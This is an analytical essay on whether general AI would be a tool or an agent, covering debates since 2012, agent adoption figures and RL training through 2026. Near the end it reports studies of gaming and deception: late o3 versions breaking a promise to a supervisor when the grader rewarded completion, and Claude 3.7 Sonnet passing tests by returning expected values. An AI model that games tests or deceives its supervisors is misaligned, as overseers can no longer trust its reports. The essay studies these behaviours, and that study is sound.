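| Addison | General AI need not be agentic | Both sides fairly wrong, though Karnofsky was right on this point |
| Habryka | Current LLMs are extremely non-agentic | Overstated |
| Kokotajlo | People will build agents by default | Right, with a test for 2028 |
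| RobertM | The distinction matters for safety | Mostly wrong |
| First LessWrong user | Tools come first, then agents | Karnofsky early, Gwern in the end |
| Cauldron argument | General AI will take simple goals to extremes | Wrong so far |

Many of these verdicts are compatible. Addison was describing the systems of April 2023, while Kokotajlo was describing how AI was changing, and Addison agreed with him about the probable outcome. Addison and Habryka disagreed mainly about how much agency to attribute to the same chatbot. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that nearly the whole dispute depended on what "tool-like" means and how to measure it, and that settling this might take substantial scientific progress. Checking whether a person approves each action is much easier, but it cannot show whether a system has aims of its own.

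None of West's respondents directly tested Gwern's claim that agents would be more intelligent. Addison came closest, by expressing surprise that so much ability had come with so little agency.

### Where the intelligence comes from

The computer scientist Boaz Barak took up that claim in May 2023 in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, which compares intelligence to physical strength. Barak is much weaker than the strongwoman Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300 kg yoke for 24 meters in under 20 seconds, but he is stronger than she is when he drives a forklift. That strength belongs to the driver and forklift together, and the forklift needs no goals. He thought a pretrained LLM could similarly supply intelligence to any agent that used it, whether a person or another AI.

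Barak accepted that agents were useful and that people would build them, and he did not argue that humans must always stay in the loop. He disagreed about where an agent's ability would come from. By his estimate, pretraining used 99.9% of the computation behind a model like GPT-3.5, and the "adapter" that made it a useful chatbot used the other 0.1%. He argued that a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4 would likewise get most of its intelligence from a predictor that had never traded.

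Barak's reason was that nobody could make 3.6 trillion adjustments to a model by having it act and then wait for a reward each time. (A figure in the trillions better fits the number of predictions, because developers usually combine many predictions into each adjustment.) At one second each, 3.6 trillion consecutive actions would take about 114,000 years. A million copies acting at once would need only 42 days, but they would also need a million places to act, which is easy to arrange in a simulated game of Go but hard in a hospital. A model learning to predict the next word of existing text doesn't have to wait for a reward.

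This is a serious objection to Gwern's second claim, but the share of computation spent on part of a model's training doesn't measure how much ability that part adds. The last thousandth of the computation could teach a model something that makes it far more useful, such as when to check its work. One commenter on Barak's post agreed that prediction mostly gives a model intelligence without agency, but pointed out that the result "can very easily be turned into an agent" and that competition pushes people to do so. Barak's picture also matters for safety, because if many agents draw on the same predictor, a world of many competing agents becomes more likely than one in which a single agent dominates. He said that such a world might be different without being safer.

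In 2023, a LessWrong commenter wrote that LLMs showed a surprising lack of agency, and that no alignment theorist had predicted such a gap between intelligence and agency. Gwern replied that they showed "an enormous amount of agency", because they learn to imitate agents from text that agents wrote. He added that LLMs could usefully control robots without further training, and that it had taken somebody only a few weeks in June 2020 to connect OpenAI's model to a computer's command line and try to make it autonomous. Since then, OpenAI had given its models hundreds of plugins for tasks such as browsing the web and making phone calls.

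The commenter answered that an LLM will use whatever tools people give it but has no visible drive to change the world, and that LLMs "react to stimuli, then go silent again". Both descriptions fit the systems of 2023. The plugins and the command line support Gwern's prediction that people would let models act, which didn't require the models to have drives of their own.

His point about imitation gives less support to the claim that agents are more intelligent. In 2016 he had contrasted agents that learn by acting with tools that learn from fixed data. GPT-3 and GPT-4 got most of their ability from fixed data, so by that definition LLMs were evidence for Barak. By 2023 he was describing LLMs as RL agents trained "offline", on records of what other agents had done. That is a recognized way to describe imitation learning, but if a model trained on a fixed body of text also counts as an agent,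 there are very few tools left for agents to outperform.

Gwern's criticism was better supported on transparency. In another 2023 comment, he wrote that Amodei had believed in 2013 that people could easily confine neural networks to answering questions, and that such networks would look up facts in databases and reason by visible logical steps. He criticized these views. When someone objected that LLMs did mostly just answer questions, Gwern replied that they were far more human-like than Amodei had suggested, and that nothing inside them resembled looking things up in a database. Karnofsky had also expected people to be able to see how a tool reached its answers, but ChatGPT's users could not see this, even though they could read everything it displayed.

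## What the move to agents shows, 2023 to 2026

The agents that companies sold in 2026 used the same kind of loop as the hobbyists' programs of April 2023. The LLM writes an action, ordinary software executes it, and the result goes back to the model. An agent fixing a bug, for example, can edit a file, run the project's tests, read the error messages and try another edit. The biggest change since 2023 is that developers now use RL to train models on tasks like this one, so the models have practiced recovering from failed steps before companies sell them.

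### How much work people hand over

People will delegate a job only if the agent can finish it. To test whether agents can, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for pay on freelance platforms. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including game development, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the original brief and files and works alone. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

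In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the index's projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client, and a client could still inspect the files before using them. The index therefore measures whether people can leave an agent alone during a job, which is a weaker test than whether they can stop checking the result.

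Even with a success rate of 41.3%, the agent failed nearly three projects in five. A client who hired it would still need someone to separate its good work from its bad, which takes skill and time. Mazeika and colleagues used human judges in 2025 because automated systems could not yet assess such complex work.

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared use of OpenAI's Codex, which can run commands and edit files, with use of ChatGPT, which people mostly use for conversation. They counted users over 28 days in mid-2026, and also output tokens, the small units of text that a model generates.

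| Accounts | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own workers | Almost all | 99.8% |

The token figures make delegation look more common than it is, because long jobs generate much more text. If a question produces 500 tokens and a delegated job produces 50,000, one job among a hundred requests accounts for about half the tokens. Codex and ChatGPT also overlap. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns used an outside tool such as a web search, as did 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. Even so, the gap between individuals and organizations is large, and the number of weekly Codex users had grown more than fivefold since January.

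Most people still used AI chat mainly for advice and drafts. According to Anthropic, 52% of conversations on its Claude website in November 2025 were "augmented" (the person and the model worked together) and 45% were "automated" (the person handed over the task). Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the augmented share had risen slightly by February. Even an automated conversation may be ordinary tool use. For example, a request to translate a document counts as automated, though the user only gets a text to read. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), conversations most often produced explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%). This is close to the default Karnofsky described.

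Karnofsky had doubted that reasonable people would be tempted to connect such a system to something that acts. By mid-2026, most individuals had not done so, although OpenAI offered Codex on its free plan. About one in six users at organizations had, and Johnston and colleagues found that use was growing fastest among people who were not software developers.

The companies that make agents are also running into the delay that Gwern predicted, because people are becoming the slowest part of the job. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 agents there were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that 80% of the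 delays in Claude sessions at the company came from agents waiting for a person. Gwern expected firms to respond by dropping human review. Anthropic's employees have partly done so, building software to monitor their agents instead of reading everything, but the delays show that they had also kept people in the loop even though it slowed the work considerably.

### Approval as a setting

Karnofsky argued that a programmer can choose whether a program's last step reports a plan or executes it. This is still true of the software around LLMs. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* explains that ChatGPT and the company's agents use the same underlying models, but the agents also have tools to work with a person's computer. The program that runs the agent's loop can ask for approval before every command, only before risky ones, or never.

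The product also affects how people work, even when the model is the same. Anthropic rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much users left to the model's judgment in each session. Sessions with its Sonnet models scored 0.26 points higher in Claude Code, an agent for programmers, than in its other products. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

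Approving every step is possible, but heavy users could not keep up. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the top 1% of daily users at the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day by using many agents at once. Someone who spent an eight-hour day reviewing 60 hours of work would have eight minutes for each hour. These users can still check the results, or a sample of them.

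Karnofsky had allowed for people to remove review gradually, as experience showed that it was safe. Suppose a clinic tries this with an AI that prescribes acne cream. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterward, and then they check only a sample. The system changes from a tool to an agent at the 101st patient, when it starts prescribing without prior approval.

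Staged review catches common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. If 1 patient in 20 would get a bad prescription, the chance of seeing none among the first 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the physicians would almost certainly notice. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none among the first 500 is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Missing rare mistakes is probably acceptable for acne cream, but it would be much less acceptable for a system whose rare mistakes could kill.

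Calculating and acting are harder to separate in training. Karnofsky's tool would calculate the same answer whether or not it then acted on it, but a modern model may have learned to plan by carrying out millions of actions. Switching off execution afterward lets the user reject the model's proposals, but those proposals still come from that training.

### What reinforcement learning added

Gwern had claimed that learning by acting would make systems more intelligent, and Barak had answered that nearly all of an agent's ability would come from pretraining on fixed text. An experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek gives a fairly direct measure of what RL adds. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with a model that had been through pretraining but had no further training in how to reason. The researchers gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic, without any worked solutions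 by people. The model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each problem. A simple program rewarded an answer for being correct and for following the required format. The training method then compared each answer with the others in its group:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the other 12 earn nothing, and we ignore the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers like the 4 correct ones more likely and answers like the other 12 less likely.

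The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. But its reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added human-like examples and further stages of training to make DeepSeek-R1.

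Barak had doubted that anyone could train a model through trillions of rounds of action and reward, but DeepSeek's result shows that a small amount of RL can add a lot of ability. DeepSeek multiplied the score by five using about 5.3 million answers (10,400 training steps with 512 answers each).

However, the method works only if pretraining has already produced a model that is sometimes right. When all 16 answers to a problem are wrong and earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solved a problem once in a million attempts would get a correct answer in about 1 of every 62,500 groups of 16. Barak was right that pretraining contributes most of a model's ability, but his comparison with a forklift does not account for how much RL improves what the model can do with its knowledge.

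DeepSeek-R1-Zero acted only by writing answers for a program to check, and people could use the finished model purely as a tool. The experiment supports Gwern's claim about learning by trial and error, but it does not test whether permission to act makes a model smarter while people are using it. A 2026 result from Anthropic comes closer to testing that. The company reported that its newest model had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, meaning that it wrote the proof so that a computer can check every step. An agent can run the checker itself, which is about as harmless as an action can be, and find out at once which step failed. With a tool, a person would have to run the checker each time, which would be far too slow over thousands of attempts. This gives agents an advantage on hard intellectual work, though one success is not enough to tell how much the checker contributed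 and how much came from a better model.

### Models that side with the grader

Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool like Google Maps to trick its user. RL complicates this, because it adjusts a model toward whatever earns a high score from the grader, the program that judges its answers. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two are hard to tell apart, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

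Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They made two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers used training instead of putting these claims in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved the prompt or realized it was being tested.

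Both copies then faced the same coding task, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool but could not finish without it. The researchers ran the test on early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a single RL run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
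|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also widened on a second test, in which the model had an incentive to falsify reports to regulators. Before testing honesty, the researchers had tried the method on harmless choices, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions followed the grader more over users, leaders or an invented European law. When the grader was not involved, as when users and leaders disagreed, training changed the model's choices much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

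The method may be biased toward the grader. When the researchers tried it on a model they had trained to please users, three of four tests suggested that the model slightly favored the grader. They attributed this to the training not having fully worked. However, a constant bias could not explain the main result, which is that the gap grew between the early and late versions.

These results are good evidence against relying on the comparison with Google Maps. Nobody told the late model to deceive its supervisor, yet in one published example it reasoned that the task required a broken promise, made the promise, and broke it without telling the user. The results are much weaker evidence for the kind of agent that MIRI feared. These versions lacked the safety training that OpenAI normally adds, and the researchers had created the conflict. Following a grader's wishes during one task also falls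 far short of pursuing a goal for months.

The problem also doesn't depend on whether the model can act. A model trained in this way that only displays answers could still show one that a grader would like and leave out something the user needed to know. Leaving out the last step, acting on the answer, as Karnofsky proposed, would protect the user from actions nobody approved, but it would not make the answer honest.

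Some researchers still want to build AI as a tool for this reason. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI". It would form theories that explain its observations and answer questions with explicit probabilities, and its designers would avoid training it to act or to please people. It could help with research, or estimate whether an agent's next action was dangerous so that other software could block it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), responds to the more common view that AIs are just tools. It argues that engineers cannot make a model docile just by wanting it to be, and that training for effectiveness tends to produce more driven systems. It cites Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which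 sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects ordinary training to produce tools, but Bengio does not expect that and proposes to train AI differently. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what people should build, and a forecast of what companies would build cannot settle that.

### Kokotajlo's test in December 2026

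Kokotajlo gave his forecast until April 2028, but the result is already fairly clear. He would count himself very wrong only if four conditions all held for the most AGI-like systems. The first, that they are still basically autocomplete, is false in any sense that matters for his forecast. Models still write one token after another, but RL has trained them to produce answers that work, whether or not those answers resemble existing text.

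His second condition, that systems could not take long series of actions without people, is false. Anthropic says its models can operate autonomously for hours, and the projects in the Remote Labor Index would usually take a person more than a day.

Online learning is harder to score. An agent can save notes and read them on a later job, and Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users relied on "skills", which are reusable instructions for complex work. Neither notes nor skills change the numbers inside the model. If Kokotajlo meant that the model itself must keep learning while people use it, they would not count, and this condition may still hold.

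The last condition was that any such limits had nothing to do with people coordinating to slow progress toward agentic AGI. As of December 2026, no agreement had stopped companies from competing to sell agents, and any remaining weakness in online learning probably reflects technical difficulty, so this condition may hold too.

Long autonomous runs are enough to keep his forecast from failing, even if the last two conditions hold. They do not establish his larger claim that AI was heading toward the sort of agent MIRI had worried about. The second condition could become true by April 2028 only if the best systems lost an ability they already have. The most likely cause would be an agreement or law restricting agents, but then the fourth condition would fail.
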